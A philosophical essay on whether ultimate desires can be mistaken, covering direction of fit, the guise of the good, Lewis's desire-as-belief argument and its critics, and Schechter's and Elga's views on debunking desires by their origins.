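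Still, the formula for belief seems partly right. People hold a belief on the condition that it is true. It is very odd to say "I believe the shop is open, but it isn't", because the second half takes back the first. "I want the shop to be open, but it isn't" is an ordinary thing to say.

Frost thinks the idea of direction of fit is "hopeless", because it requires belief and desire to be mirror images. On Frost's view, a belief has a built-in standard of correctness, which is truth or perhaps knowledge. The practical counterpart of a belief is an event, something a person does, and its standard is success. The man with the margarine made a mistake in his shopping, but on this view his desire for butter has no comparable standard.

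Sobel and Copp are equally critical of direction of fit, yet they say in passing that "of course, desires are not capable of truth". They expect a better account of the difference to draw on many features of belief and desire, including their roles in inference. For example, if you believe that it will rain heavily, you can infer that the river will rise, but wanting heavy rain doesn't let you infer anything about the river. So these critics dispute the usual explanation of why desires can't be true or false, but they accept that desires can't be. Their agreement supports the third step of the Humean argument better than any of the definitions does.

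### A desire for rain in a drought

Suppose that a farmer in a drought believes it will rain on Tuesday and also wants it to, and then Tuesday is dry. His belief was mistaken, but he made no mistake in having the desire, even though it went unsatisfied. The belief's accuracy condition and the desire's satisfaction condition are easy to confuse because rain on Tuesday would have met both.

Satisfying a desire doesn't show that it was right, either. If a spiteful neighbour wants the farmer's barn to burn down, and lightning burns it down, he has got what he wanted, but it would be strange to say his desire had turned out to be correct.

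The likelihood ratio compares how likely someone is to hold a belief if it is true with how likely they are to hold it if it is false. To test whether desires differ from beliefs, we can calculate the same ratio for a desire, replacing truth with satisfaction. Suppose the farmer wakes up wanting rain on 30% of wet days and 90% of dry ones, because wet days come in runs and he gets tired of them. The ratio is 0.3/0.9, or one third. If his *beliefs* about rain followed this pattern, he ought to distrust them, because his believing that it would rain should lower a 50% chance of rain to 25%. But a low ratio isn't a defect in a desire. People often want what they don't have, and a desire for rain is no worse for being most common in dry weather.

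*Vagaries of Desire* (Airaksinen, 2019) describes a related difference between belief and desire. If you have good evidence that a man is a crook, you ought to believe that he is one. But if you find something desirable, you may still pass it by, and Airaksinen thinks it makes no sense to say afterwards, "I ought to have desired it." This seems true of a classic car, but it is much less clear for a father who has never cared whether his children are happy, and who might one day say that he ought to have wanted them to be. Allan Gibbard, whom Airaksinen criticises, holds that the desirable just is what one ought to desire. They disagree about whether desires are subject to some standard other than satisfaction, and the drought example can't settle that.

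### The same division in decision theory

Expected utility theory, the standard mathematical model of rational choice, keeps the two kinds of state apart in its arithmetic. Probabilities represent how likely the agent thinks the possible states of the world are, and utilities represent how much the agent wants the possible outcomes. To evaluate an act, we multiply the utility of its outcome in each state by the probability of that state, and add up the results:

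expected utility of an act = sum over states of (probability of the state × utility of the act's outcome in that state)

By the next summer the drought is over, and the farmer has hay to cut. If he cuts it today and the weather stays dry, he will have excellent hay, but rain would ruin it. If he waits a week, he will have mediocre hay whether or not it rains today.

| Act | Utility if it rains today | Utility if it stays dry | Expected utility at a 20% chance of rain | Expected utility at a 60% chance of rain |
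|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut today | 0 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Wait a week | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

At breakfast he thinks the chance of rain is 20%, so he prefers to cut today. Then he hears a forecast and raises the chance to 60%, which is above the 40% at which his ranking changes, so he now prefers to wait. The new evidence reverses his preference between the two acts but doesn't change any of the utilities. If he learns that the forecast was a hoax, he should go back to 20%, but he has no reason to revise the utility of 10 that he assigns to excellent hay.

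The utilities stay fixed only if the outcomes are fully specified, that is, if their descriptions include everything the agent cares about. In a version of Hume's fruit example, suppose that eating a delicious fruit has a utility of 5 and eating a bland one has a utility of 0. If you are 90% sure that this fruit is delicious, eating it has an expected utility of 4.5. If someone persuades you that the chance is only 10%, this drops to 0.5. You no longer much want the fruit, but you would enjoy a delicious one as much as ever. The expected utility of "eating this fruit" changed because that description leaves out whether the fruit is delicious, which is what you care about.

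This result comes from how the model is set up, so it isn't independent proof that evidence has no bearing on ultimate desires. The modeler chooses to represent the effect of evidence as a change in probabilities, and when a utility seems to change, they can usually describe the outcomes in more detail so that the utilities stay fixed. Suppose the farmer learns that he cares about good hay only because a hypnotist made him, and he stops caring. The 10 in the table then changes. The standard theory has no rule for such changes, so we can't use it to judge whether this one was rational.

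A moral realist could use the same arithmetic to represent evidence about value by assigning a probability to a claim such as "animal suffering matters in itself." An argument about animals might then change how highly she ranks an outcome, even if she already knew every other fact about it. Hume would object that there is no such fact to be uncertain about, but he would need an argument for this from outside decision theory.

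### How much this secures

The third step of the argument was that ultimate desires have no accuracy conditions. The drought example supports the narrower claim that a desire for rain is not inaccurate merely because it doesn't rain. To reach the third step, we would have to add that a desire for rain has nothing else to be accurate about.

Desires might be open to error in the way fears are. A fear that a dog will bite is unfitting if the dog was never dangerous, but it isn't mistaken merely because the dog doesn't bite. Similarly, if wanting rain involves rain seeming good, the farmer's desire could be wrong about whether rain would be good, whether or not it rains.

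The Humean can fairly reply that anyone who claims this further kind of error exists has to argue for it, since even the sharpest critics of direction of fit agree that desires are not true or false. The third step is therefore a reasonable starting assumption, but so far nobody in this dispute has proved it.

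## Do desires present their objects as good?

The idea that a desire could be wrong about whether its object is good comes from a thesis philosophers call the guise of the good, that whenever we desire something, we see it as good in some way. *The Guise of the Good*, a survey of the debate, finds the thesis in Plato, Aristotle and Aquinas. It also gives a negative version, that we don't desire to do something if we see nothing good in doing it.

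The thesis that desires present their objects as good is weaker than it sounds. "Good" stands in for more specific evaluations, such as agreeable, beautiful or the lesser evil, so someone who wants a third slice of cake only has to see something agreeable in it. They can be wrong about that, and they can also think that eating it would be a bad idea overall. They don't need a separate desire for goodness that the desire for cake serves. But the thesis is supposed to hold because of what desire is, not just because most people happen to be like this.

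If the thesis is true, desires seem to have accuracy conditions. A desire would be accurate if its object is good in the way it seems to be, and inaccurate otherwise, whether or not the desire is satisfied. The spiteful neighbour who got his barn fire was still mistaken if the fire seemed good to him and nothing about it was good. Ultimate desires could be mistaken in the same way, so the third step of the Humean argument would be false.

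### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn's essay "Putting Rationality in Its Place" (1993) contains a well-known argument for the thesis. Quinn describes a man in an odd state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. The man isn't trying to hear music or news, doesn't mind silence, and sees nothing good in a radio's being on. Quinn thinks this state gives him no reason at all to turn on radios and doesn't help us see any sense in what he does.

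The man has a desire on Smith's dispositional account, because when he perceives that the radio is off, his state persists and disposes him to turn it on. Yet it sounds strained to say that he *wants* the radios on. If he found the murmur of voices comforting, he would be an ordinary person with a harmless habit. The difference is that he would then see some point in turning the radios on.

Anscombe observed that if someone asks for a saucer of mud and we ask what they want it for, we expect to hear what is desirable about having one. "It reminds me of the river at home" would be enough. If they insist that they want it for no purpose and that there is nothing desirable about it, we are unsure what they mean by "want".

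Quinn's case shows fairly convincingly that an ordinary desire involves more than a bare disposition to act, but it doesn't show that the rest is an evaluation. The man also takes no pleasure in the prospect of a working radio and never daydreams about one. A Humean could say that this pleasure and daydreaming are what he lacks, or that he does have a desire, of the kind we call a compulsion.

### Belief or appearance

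Defenders of the thesis disagree about what it is to "see" something as good. In *Desire as Belief* (2021), Gregory holds that wanting to do something just is believing that you have a reason to do it. *The Guise of the Good* reports two advantages that he had earlier claimed for talking about reasons instead of goodness. The first is that some people seem to act on what they take to be reasons without aiming at any good they could name. The second is that reasons for action have an obvious connection with action, which goodness lacks. Joseph Raz defends a belief view of intention, on which intending to do something includes believing that it has some value. The person needn't be thinking about this value at the time, as long as the belief is part of what explains their action.

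Versions of this view that treat desires as beliefs have trouble with weakness of will. Consider a smoker who thinks smoking is bad in every way, and who denies that even the pleasure is worth having. He still wants a cigarette. If his desire is a belief that smoking is good in some way, he believes both that it is good in some way and that it is good in no way. People do contradict themselves, but it is hard to believe that every reluctant smoker does.

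Stampe, Oddie and Sergio Tenenbaum instead treat desires as appearances of goodness. (Karl Schafer has also compared the rational force of desire with that of perception.) The three model desire on illusions such as the Müller-Lyer figure, in which one of two equal lines looks longer because its arrowheads point the opposite way from the other's. Once you measure the lines, you stop believing that one is longer, but it still looks longer. Similarly, the cigarette can still look good to the smoker after he has concluded that it isn't, and neither case involves a contradiction.

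Tenenbaum offers a test that seems to favour the guise of the good in general. He thinks it is paradoxical to say "I desire to use eye drops, but there is nothing good about using them", just as it is paradoxical to say "I believe it is raining, but it is false that it is raining." The remark about eye drops is odd, but people giving up smoking do say things like "I'm dying for a cigarette, and there's nothing good about having one." That sounds more like "that line looks longer, but it isn't" than like the remark about rain. This suggests that if desires involve goodness at all, they are appearances of goodness rather than beliefs about it.

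However, the appearance version has to explain what it is for a cigarette to look good. We can explain what it is for a line to look longer without mentioning any desire. If we can only say that the cigarette attracts the smoker, then "it looks good to him" just means that he wants it. *The Guise of the Good* warns that the thesis becomes trivial if the desire is more fundamental than the appearance. On such a view, the desire also couldn't be accurate or inaccurate, because a mere attraction doesn't represent the cigarette as being any particular way.

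### Wanting what is bad

In "Desiring the Bad" (1979), Michael Stocker argues that people can judge something good without wanting it, and want something without seeing it as good. People who are in despair or worn out may see that something would be good and have no wish for it, while people in a rage may want to hurt someone precisely because it would hurt.

Despair doesn't refute the basic thesis that we see good in whatever we desire, because that thesis allows us to see good in things we don't desire. But it is awkward for anyone who equates desiring something with seeing it as good. Oddie and Tenenbaum have to hold that the despairing person knows the thing is good but it no longer *appears* good to them. That seems right about many cases, since depressed people often describe the world this way. Despair is harder for Gregory to explain, because the person apparently still believes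 there is a reason, so on his view they should still have the desire. He would have to say that despair stops the desire from moving them.

Milton's Satan is the usual example of someone who wants the bad because it is bad. Anscombe replies that Satan does see something good in his rebellion, the "intact liberty" of a will that doesn't submit. David Velleman objects that this makes him "a rather sappy Satan", who loves the good like everyone else. Raz says instead that Satan isn't acting for reasons at all, and that we understand him because we understand the allure of being contrary. But that allure looks like a desire, so Raz's reply protects a thesis about intentions but gives up the corresponding thesis about desires.

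Others have suggested that the thesis is a generalization like "birds lay eggs", which is true even though many birds never lay any. On this reading, a satanic desire is defective and doesn't refute the thesis. This is a reasonable defense, but it weakens the thesis's implications for debunking, because a debunker could no longer assume that a given ultimate desire presents its object as good. The strange desires that people most want to debunk would be the most likely exceptions.

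Kieran Setiya describes a father who runs from a burning house without warning his family. The father can consistently say that the danger is his reason for running but doesn't justify it. Setiya concludes that people can act for a reason without thinking it a good one. This counts against versions of the view that require a belief, such as Raz's. But the father presumably sees something good in staying alive, so the example doesn't show that anyone wants something that doesn't seem good to them in any way.

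A dog or a baby can want its dinner, presumably without having a concept of goodness. Jennifer Hawkins argues that babies have "evaluative impressions", experiences in which doing something, such as grabbing a toy, feels as if it makes sense. Tenenbaum's simpler answer is that goodness need not be part of what a desire represents. Your belief that it is raining aims at truth even if you have no further belief about truth. He thinks a desire can likewise aim at goodness in a creature that never thinks about goodness. If so, the dog's desire could be mistaken, just as its belief about where the bowl is could be.

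Velleman challenges this comparison. He accepts that desiring something involves treating it as good, but he denies that this is an attempt to be right about what is good. A child who pretends that a stick is a sword, for example, treats it as a sword without trying to be right about what it is, and so makes no mistake. On Velleman's view, a desire aims at its own satisfaction, whether or not that would be good. This seems to be the most important objection for our purposes, since it could be right even if every desire presents its object as good. To argue that desires can be mistaken, a defender of the thesis has to show that they are more like beliefs or perceptions than like the child's pretending.

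### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

David Lewis tried to show that desires could not be beliefs about goodness. *Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1988) begins with an academic department choosing between two candidates. Neiss is your old friend and good company. Meane is the opposite, but is slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that this would be good. An opponent of Hume says that a belief has moved you against all your desires. Lewis replies that you also had a "cold" desire to hire the best candidate, one that gave you no pleasure, and that cold desires can move people too.

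An opponent could accept this and claim that the cold desire simply *is* the belief about what would be good. To test the claim, Lewis put it in the language of decision theory. Let A be any proposition and let V(A) be how much a rational person values A's being true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let C(A is good) be that person's credence, or degree of belief, that A would be good. The desire-as-belief thesis is then:

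V(A) = C(A is good)

The thesis has to hold both before and after the person learns something. Lewis added the condition that learning that A is true should not change how much you value A. Bradley and List later named this condition "invariance". In the decision theory he used, the value of A is already an average over the ways A might come true, weighted by how likely each would be *given* A. You therefore already suppose that A is true when you assign the value, so learning that it is true seems to add nothing.

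The two requirements together imply that your credence that A is good must be the same before and after you learn A. In symbols, with the stroke for "given that":

C(A is good | A) = C(A is good)

So A and its goodness must be statistically independent, and stay independent whatever else you learn. Lewis's 1996 sequel shows that this is impossible. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, reconstructs the proof using a person who learns that either A is true or A is good.

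Suppose that A is the reopening of a railway line. You are 50% confident that the line will reopen and 50% confident that its reopening would be good, and you treat the two claims as independent. Then someone reliable tells you that at least one of them is true.

| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| The line reopens, which is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The line reopens, which is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
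| The line stays closed, but reopening would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The line stays closed, and reopening would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |

The news rules out the last possibility and leaves the other three equally likely. Your credence that reopening would be good rises from 1/2 to 2/3. But your credence that it would be good *given that the line reopens* is still 1/2, since the two possibilities in which the line reopens are equally likely. The two credences now differ, so A and its goodness are no longer independent.

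According to the desire-as-belief thesis, you should now value the reopening at 2/3. If you then learn that the line will reopen, your credence in the reopening's goodness falls to 1/2, because the cryptic remark is then true whether or not the reopening is good. The thesis therefore requires the value to fall to 1/2 as well, but invariance requires it to stay at 2/3. Lewis concluded that we must give up either the thesis or the standard rule for updating credences, and he gave up the thesis.

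### Ways around the result

Some critics think that the formula misstated the view. *Absolute value as belief* (2010) credits Ruth Weintraub with showing that no sensible opponent of Hume would endorse it. The formula makes the strength of a desire depend only on how sure you are that something is good, but it seems to depend also on how good you think the thing is. You can be certain that a biscuit would be good and want it only a little, or be only 10% confident that an experimental drug would do your child any good and want it desperately. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, therefore replaces credence in goodness with expected goodness. If you think it equally likely that the railway would do 8 units of good or 2, you should value it at 5, even though you are certain that it would be good. Broome argues that this thesis is consistent with decision theory and that Humeans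 should accept it too. However, Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases, so adding degrees of goodness may not remove the difficulty.

Invariance is also open to doubt. Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, show that it conflicts with the standard formulation of the decision theory Lewis assumed. That formulation gives a value of zero to anything already certain, roughly because it measures how welcome news of it would be, and what you already know isn't news. Learning that the line will reopen would therefore change the value of the reopening to zero, whatever its value was before.

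Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, show that desire as belief and invariance can both hold if we separate facts from values. They describe each possible world in two parts, one settling every non-evaluative fact and the other settling what is good. If the probability of each world is the product of the probabilities of its two parts, purely factual news can't change your credences about value. Suppose a minister backs the railway, and your credence that the line will reopen rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Your credence that reopening would be good stays at 0.5, and so does your credence that it would be good given that the line reopens. Lewis's example causes trouble because "either it reopens or that would be good" is partly about facts and partly about values.

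Some facts do seem to bear on whether the railway would be good, such as whether anyone would use it. Bradley and List think the desire-as-belief thesis is least objectionable when A settles all the non-evaluative facts, including the number of passengers. The only remaining uncertainty is then how good those facts are. Outcomes in the farmer's table are fully specified in the same way.

For mixed evidence, Bradley and List would give up invariance. They draw an analogy with evaluating a decathlete. If you are a poor sprinter and a good high-jumper, you may prefer standards of athleticism that favour jumping, but if you learn that you will sprint well, you may come to prefer the opposite. When what is true and what is good are correlated, it isn't surprising that learning the truth changes your evaluation. They conclude that Lewis's argument is valid only when one of its premises is implausible.

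If purely factual news never affects credences about value, then news about where a conviction came from doesn't affect them either, because that news is also factual. The likelihood ratio for every value judgement is then 1 from the start, so having a conviction was never evidence for it, and learning that it came from a pill or from evolution could not take any evidence away. A debunker who thinks that desires are beliefs therefore needs to allow correlations between facts and values, and to give up invariance where they occur.

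Campbell objects to a different part of the argument. He argues that if the desire-as-belief thesis is true, your credence that A is good must equal your credence that *something good happens*, given A. That credence already supposes A, so learning A cannot change it, and the required independence always holds. Lewis's example treats A and its goodness as separate propositions that could overlap in any proportion, and Campbell thinks this assumes the thesis is false. But Lewis argued in earlier work that no proposition can have a probability that always matches a conditional probability in this way. Campbell admits that Lewis could use that result against the thesis, but points out that this would be a new argument and that the result is controversial.

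It seems that Lewis refuted one equation under assumptions that his opponents have good reasons to reject. Gregory doesn't need the equation, because he can say that a desire is a belief about reasons and that its strength depends on how weighty the person takes those reasons to be. The appearance version needs it even less, because how good something looks doesn't have to match anyone's credence that it is good. After measuring the Müller-Lyer lines, for example, you have almost no credence that they differ in length, but they look as different as before.

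### What learning the origin would do

Suppose Ravi wants to be remembered after he dies, and wants this for its own sake. He then learns that a childhood tutor tossed a coin to decide whether to instil this wish in him or a wish to be forgotten.

If Ravi's desire is a belief that he has a reason to seek to be remembered, the discovery undermines it just as the pill undermines a belief about Waterloo. Unless he can find other support for the belief, he should give it up, and on Gregory's view that means he would no longer want to be remembered.

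If the desire is an appearance, it may well persist after Ravi learns its origin. Learning how the arrowheads produce the illusion doesn't make the lines look equal, and learning about the coin need not make posthumous fame look less attractive. But Ravi would no longer be justified in concluding from this attraction that fame is worth having, as in Schechter's hallucination case.

Schechter mentions a broader sense of "debunk", in which information debunks a state if it makes using that state in reasoning in the usual way less rational. In this sense, learning the origin of an appearance does debunk it. Someone who knows about the Müller-Lyer illusion won't cut planks to length by eye if they have arrowheads painted on them. Similarly, Ravi would have less reason to let the attraction of fame guide his plans, however strongly he still felt it. An economist who inferred his preferences from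 his choices might then report that his preference for fame had gone.

(The comparison isn't perfect. It costs nothing to ignore an illusion, but an unsatisfied longing can make a person miserable. Ravi might therefore pursue fame to get some relief. But then he would be pursuing it as a means, and a pill that removed the longing would serve him equally well.)

Both versions of the threat require that an object's goodness not depend on the desire for it. Suppose that being good for Ravi just is being wanted by him. Then the tutor's coin, by determining what he would want, also determined what would be good for him. Ravi wants fame if it is good for him, and would not want it otherwise. The process that gave him his desire was arbitrary, but it could not have led him to want something that wasn't good for him, so learning about it gives him no reason for doubt.

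Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* that Lewis's proof assumes that "A is good" expresses the same proposition however the person's state of mind changes. The proof fails if calling something good means that the speaker approves of it, as on the theory that G. E. Moore called subjectivism, because what "good" expresses can then shift with the speaker's attitudes. Someone who accepts this theory can still connect desires with beliefs about goodness, but those beliefs are about the believer's own approval, and learning that a coin toss caused Ravi's approval doesn't cast doubt on whether he approves.

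Defenders of the guise of the good mostly don't want to take this route. *The Guise of the Good* reports that Tenenbaum and Raz see a conflict between their position and views that derive value or reasons from desire. They explain desire by the value people see in things, so they can't also explain value by desire. Goodness might still depend on some of Ravi's other attitudes, such as what he would want if he were better informed and had thought the matter through. The coin toss need not have settled that, so his present wish for fame could still be mistaken.

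## Can learning its origin make an ultimate desire less rational?

Ravi's coin toss undermined his wish for fame only if wanting fame involves seeing it as good. Schechter argues, without relying on that theory, that learning an ultimate desire's origin can undermine it, and he tries to stay neutral about what desires are. He begins with cases in which learning where a desire or an emotion came from seems to count against it.

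In one of his examples, an entertainer has hypnotized you into wanting to dance like a chicken. In another, you realize that you prefer a certain brand of personal care product because of a clever marketing campaign. In a third, you are afraid of lizards and learn that researchers implanted a false memory in you. He also lists a preference for jazz over pop that began with a teenager's wish to be different, and an intense anger at a friend that turns out to echo something from early childhood. In his usage, information debunks a state if having the information makes the state less rational to have, so learning about the hypnosis could debunk your wish to dance even if you still had it.

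Schechter thinks it would be strange if debunking worked differently for beliefs, desires and emotions. He therefore extends his account of belief, which is based on missing explanations, to desires and emotions by replacing "true" with "fitting", which he treats as a near synonym for "correct". Philosophers apply "fitting" to many attitudes. For example, Cosker Rowland (2017), in *Reasons or fittingness first*, says it is fitting to admire virtuous people but not evil ones.

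The general claim is that learning a state's origin debunks it by giving you reason to think there is no satisfying explanation of how you came to have a fitting state. Such an explanation must do more than show why the state is fitting. Suppose the lizards near your house are venomous, but you fear them only because of a pill. The venom explains why your fear is fitting, but it played no part in causing the fear, so your fear is fitting by luck.

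### Fittingness conditions

The account applies only to states that have a fittingness condition, which is whatever must hold for the attitude to be the right one to have towards its object. Schechter suggests conditions for a range of states, as a proof of concept:

| State | Fitting only if |
|---|---|
| Fear that something will happen | there is a prospect of its happening, and it would be bad |
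| Anger | its target is responsible for inappropriately harming something you care about |
| Sadness | you have suffered a significant loss |
| Instrumental desire | satisfying it would be a good means to the more basic thing you want |
| Realizer desire | satisfying it would be a good way of getting the more basic thing you want |
| Ultimate desire | it is authentically due to you, or you have ratified it; perhaps also, satisfying it would not be very bad for you or very bad in general |

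(A realizer desire is for something that would itself amount to getting what you want, and not merely lead to it. If you want to hear some Bach tonight, you might want to hear the cello suites as a way of doing so.)

Given this condition for fear, the lizard case closely resembles the Waterloo pill. If a pill would have made you fear lizards whether or not they were dangerous, the likelihood ratio is 1, and your fear is no evidence that they are dangerous. A low ratio did not make the farmer's desire for rain defective, but fearing something harmless seems to be a mistake.

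A Humean can accept this fairly easily, by saying that fear represents its object as dangerous and so has something like an accuracy condition. It is harder to say whether likings have one. Schechter cites Joyce as defending debunking for "likings" and "dislikings" as well as for emotions. This seems right for some. If you dislike a new colleague and then realize it is because he looks like a boy who bullied you at school, you have reason to distrust the dislike. But when you dislike a person, you usually also think he is unpleasant or untrustworthy, and he may be neither. It is much less clear what you would be getting wrong if you disliked coriander because it resembled a soap you once used.

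For ultimate desires, Schechter relies on examples. One is an ultimate desire to spend a great deal of time and effort building the fourth largest ball of twine on the East Coast and keeping it fourth largest. This desire strikes him as irrational whatever its origin. The other example is a version of the chicken dancer who wants to dance "just because", not for fun or any other end. He finds it intuitive that learning about the hypnotist would debunk even this desire.

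However, he concedes that a Humean will say that ultimate desires have no fittingness conditions, or only trivial ones that every ultimate desire meets. If the Humean is right, the account implies that nothing about the origin of ultimate desires can debunk them. So the account doesn't by itself refute the contrast between beliefs and ultimate desires, but it does make the contrast harder to defend. The Humean now has to show that ultimate desires have no substantive fittingness conditions of any kind, not just that they can't be accurate or inaccurate.

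### Do the suggested conditions explain the case?

Schechter's two suggested conditions for ultimate desires work rather differently from truth. One is that satisfying the desire must not be very bad for you. Suppose the entertainer picks at random from twenty stock suggestions, of which nineteen are harmless. Then there was a 95% chance that the dancer would end up with a wish that meets this condition, so the fact that she has one needs little explanation. Street's argument relied on the claim that almost any set of values chosen without regard to the truth would be mistaken, but most desires an entertainer might suggest aren't very bad for the person who has them.

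The authenticity condition has the opposite problem. Learning about the Waterloo pill undermines the belief that Napoleon lost without rebutting it, because it leaves open whether he did. But if a desire is fitting only when it is authentically yours, learning that a hypnotist gave it to you is direct evidence that it isn't fitting, unless you have since ratified it. This is more like reading the dispatches that describe a French victory than like learning about the pill.

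Schechter could reply that his account covers this too, since there can't be an explanation of how you came to have a fitting desire if the desire isn't fitting. He also suggests that authenticity may be part of the fittingness condition of every state that can be debunked, including belief. But then he has to avoid counting a belief as unfitting because testimony or training produced it, and he admits this is delicate.

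In a footnote, he makes a third suggestion, that any desire is fitting if and only if its object is good. This would restore the parallel with belief, since a hypnotist's choice doesn't settle whether dancing like a chicken is good. It would also bring back the disputes about whether a desire can be wrong about what is good.

If the conditions are this uncertain, most of the case against the Humean comes from the intuition about the dancer. Schechter proposes using debunking arguments to discover the fittingness conditions of various states. That seems a sensible method, but the conditions then can't independently support the intuition.

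### Can anyone revise a desire rationally?

Some objections to Schechter would rule out debunking any desire. One is that people have little control over what they want. He replies that they have just as little control over what they believe. He can't simply decide to believe that there is an elephant in the corner, yet beliefs can still be debunked. People can also do something about a desire they have come to distrust, such as leaving it out of their deliberation.

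A related objection is that desires change, but not in ways that can be rational or irrational. Schechter isn't sure that a state has to be rationally revisable to count as rational, because we might assess rationality mainly to evaluate other people, not to guide ourselves. But he thinks desires can be rationally revised anyway, because someone can realize that a desire is compulsive or arbitrary and rationally lose it.

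A Humean would dispute that people lose a desire "rationally" when they lose it because it is arbitrary. People also stop liking a song after hearing it at a funeral, and they haven't corrected an error about the song. To show that the two cases differ, Schechter would have to show that arbitrariness is a fault in an ultimate desire, which the Humean denies.

The most promising objection seems to be that origins debunk desires and emotions only by debunking beliefs. On one of several versions Schechter considers, a state can be debunked only if it is partly made up of beliefs. He doubts this because a fear that something will happen is more closely tied to motivation than an ordinary belief, harder to use in complicated inferences, and less responsive to evidence. On another version, the state needs only a content that one could believe. But perceptual experiences have contents and he thinks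 they can't be debunked, while moods such as boredom apparently can, even if they have no definite content.

He has some sympathy for a third version, on which a state loses its standing when a belief that the state's fittingness condition holds would lose its justification. But he thinks the belief and the state would then lose their standing for the same reason, with no obvious sign that the state's loss depends on the belief's.

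This is plausible for fear. If you no longer have any reason to think lizards are dangerous, your fear of them looks irrational too. For the dancer, the corresponding belief is presumably "this wish is really mine", and learning about the hypnotist certainly debunks that. The Humean can agree that she should give up the belief and still ask why she should give up the wish. If she wants all her wishes to be her own, she has a reason to give it up, but that reason comes from another desire.

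### Shaving cream

Both the hypnotist and the marketing campaign come from "Suspiciously-Formed Preferences", an unpublished talk that the philosopher Adam Elga gave in 2013. Elga's own example was a brand of shaving cream. He realized that he probably preferred it because his university had included a can in its welcome package for undergraduates. (Schechter went to the same university, and on reading this had the uncomfortable realization that the same thing had happened to him.)

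But Elga drew nearly the opposite conclusion from such cases. According to Pigliucci (2013), in *The problem with suspiciously formed desires*, he suggested that sources don't matter in themselves, and that there are only three rational grounds for reassessing a preference:

- The new information is evidence against a claim on which the preference depends. If an assassin has made you want to drink whatever glass of water is on your desk, the water may well be poisoned.
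- It is evidence that the preference goes against your real preference. You normally prefer caffeinated coffee, but this morning you asked for decaf because the cup had an eye-catching picture on it.
- It is evidence of a conflict with other preferences that should win. A jealous acquaintance pressures you into buying a flashy outfit, hoping that you will look silly. You do like flashy outfits now and then, but you hate embarrassing yourself in front of your friends much more.

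According to Elga, a suspicious source bothers people because, as a matter of experience, it tends to come with one of these grounds. Distrusting preferences from such sources is a good rule of thumb, but if you check and none of the grounds applies, you can keep the preference.

On the second ground, your "real" preference in the coffee example is just what you prefer on most mornings and on reflection, so choosing decaf conflicts with another preference you have. Elga would be relying on the preference's origin if "real" meant that it didn't come from a hypnotist.

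### Millgram's pill

Elijah Millgram thinks more is wrong with such desires than this. Schechter cites his *Practical Induction* (1997) as an argument that origins can undermine desires. Millgram's target is the instrumentalist, who holds that desires give us reasons for action without needing support from anything else. Shemmer (2005), in *Instrumentalism and Desiring at Will*, reads Millgram's argument as a reductio. If desires needed no support, we could rationally want whatever we liked, whenever we liked. Millgram thinks this is impossible in principle, even with a pill meant to produce desires on demand. He argues that it would be irrational to act on whatever state the pill produced, and that a state you think it would be crazy to act on isn't properly a desire.

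On Millgram's own view, desires depend on feelings of pleasure, which are our best guide to what is desirable. Buckareff gives an example in *Elijah Millgram, Practical Induction*. After enjoying many pints of Guinness, he concludes that it is worth drinking, much as someone might generalize from observations, whereas a desire produced by a pill is not based on any such experience.

Sydney Shoemaker replied to Millgram that if you could change your *taste* for broccoli at will, you could also change your desire to eat it. Shemmer finds the example misleading, because someone who wants broccoli for its taste wants it partly for the sake of something else. (The same is true of wanting coriander on soup, so the coriander pill is not a pure test of ultimate desires either.) Shemmer's own answer to Millgram is that if the pill produces a real desire, that desire gives you a reason to act, as any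 other desire does. If it produces something else, the pill has failed, and we learn nothing about desires from it.

On the page for a Princeton graduate seminar, *PHI533 S2014*, Elga (2014) assigned Millgram's case of a would-be car salesman and asked whether someone who learns that a desire came from a pill should count that as a reason to give it up. Millgram's argument doesn't seem to settle this. Someone who shares his sense that it would be crazy to act on such a desire will agree with him, but an instrumentalist who really has the desire will see nothing crazy about pursuing what he wants.

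### Varying the chicken dancer

Suppose Marta, a reserved tax lawyer, wakes up after a party wanting to dance like a chicken for its own sake. A friend then shows her a video of a hypnotist giving her the desire. She has never wanted anything like this before, and she would hate her clients to see her do it. Almost anyone would tell her to ignore the desire. Elga would too, on his third ground, but he would give the same advice if the desire had come to her on a country walk. To test whether the origin matters, we need versions of the case in which her other desires don't already count against this one.

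Suppose Marta *endorses* the wish. She watches the video, laughs, decides that she has been too solemn for years, and is glad to have the wish. She now seems to have little reason to give it up. Schechter can agree, since his condition allows a desire to be fitting if the person has ratified it. But the wish has the same origin as before. Only its relation to the rest of what she wants has changed, and the Humean thought that this relation was all that mattered.

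The hypnotist might also have caused Marta's endorsement. In that case, it seems to give her desire no more support than the historians give the Waterloo belief when the pill makes them convincing, and Schechter could refuse to count it as ratification. The Humean has to treat it as one more desire Marta happens to have. Millgram wouldn't count her endorsement as support in either version, because he doesn't think desires about our desires can provide the support that desires need.

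In another version, Marta learns about the hypnotist only after thirty years. She has danced like a chicken every Saturday and met most of her friends that way. It would be odd to tell her that the video gives her a reason to stop wanting to dance. But if she had believed for thirty years that Napoleon lost, purely because of the pill, the belief's age would not make it any more justified. This difference seems to support the Humean.

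But the wish may be protected because Marta has built a good deal of her life around it over thirty years, rather than because it is old. Giving it up would now conflict with many other things she wants. If she had had the wish for just as long but had never acted on it or given it much thought, its age would count for very little, and she could drop it without losing anything. Millgram could add that the Marta who did dance has learned from hundreds of Saturdays that dancing is worth doing, which is a kind of support the wish lacked at first.

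Now suppose that the wish is new and that it is *good for her*, because dancing gets her out of the house and eases her bad back. If she knows this and cares about her health, she has an excellent reason to dance, and the video doesn't affect it. If she had only assumed that the wish was good for her, because what she wants usually is, the video should make her less sure, since the hypnotist didn't choose the wish with her health in mind. This debunks her belief about the wish, not the wish itself. The wish also meets one of Schechter's conditions, since it isn't bad for her, but fails another, since it isn't authentically hers until she ratifies it. If authenticity is required, the wish is unfitting until then, which is a harsh verdict given how much good it does her.

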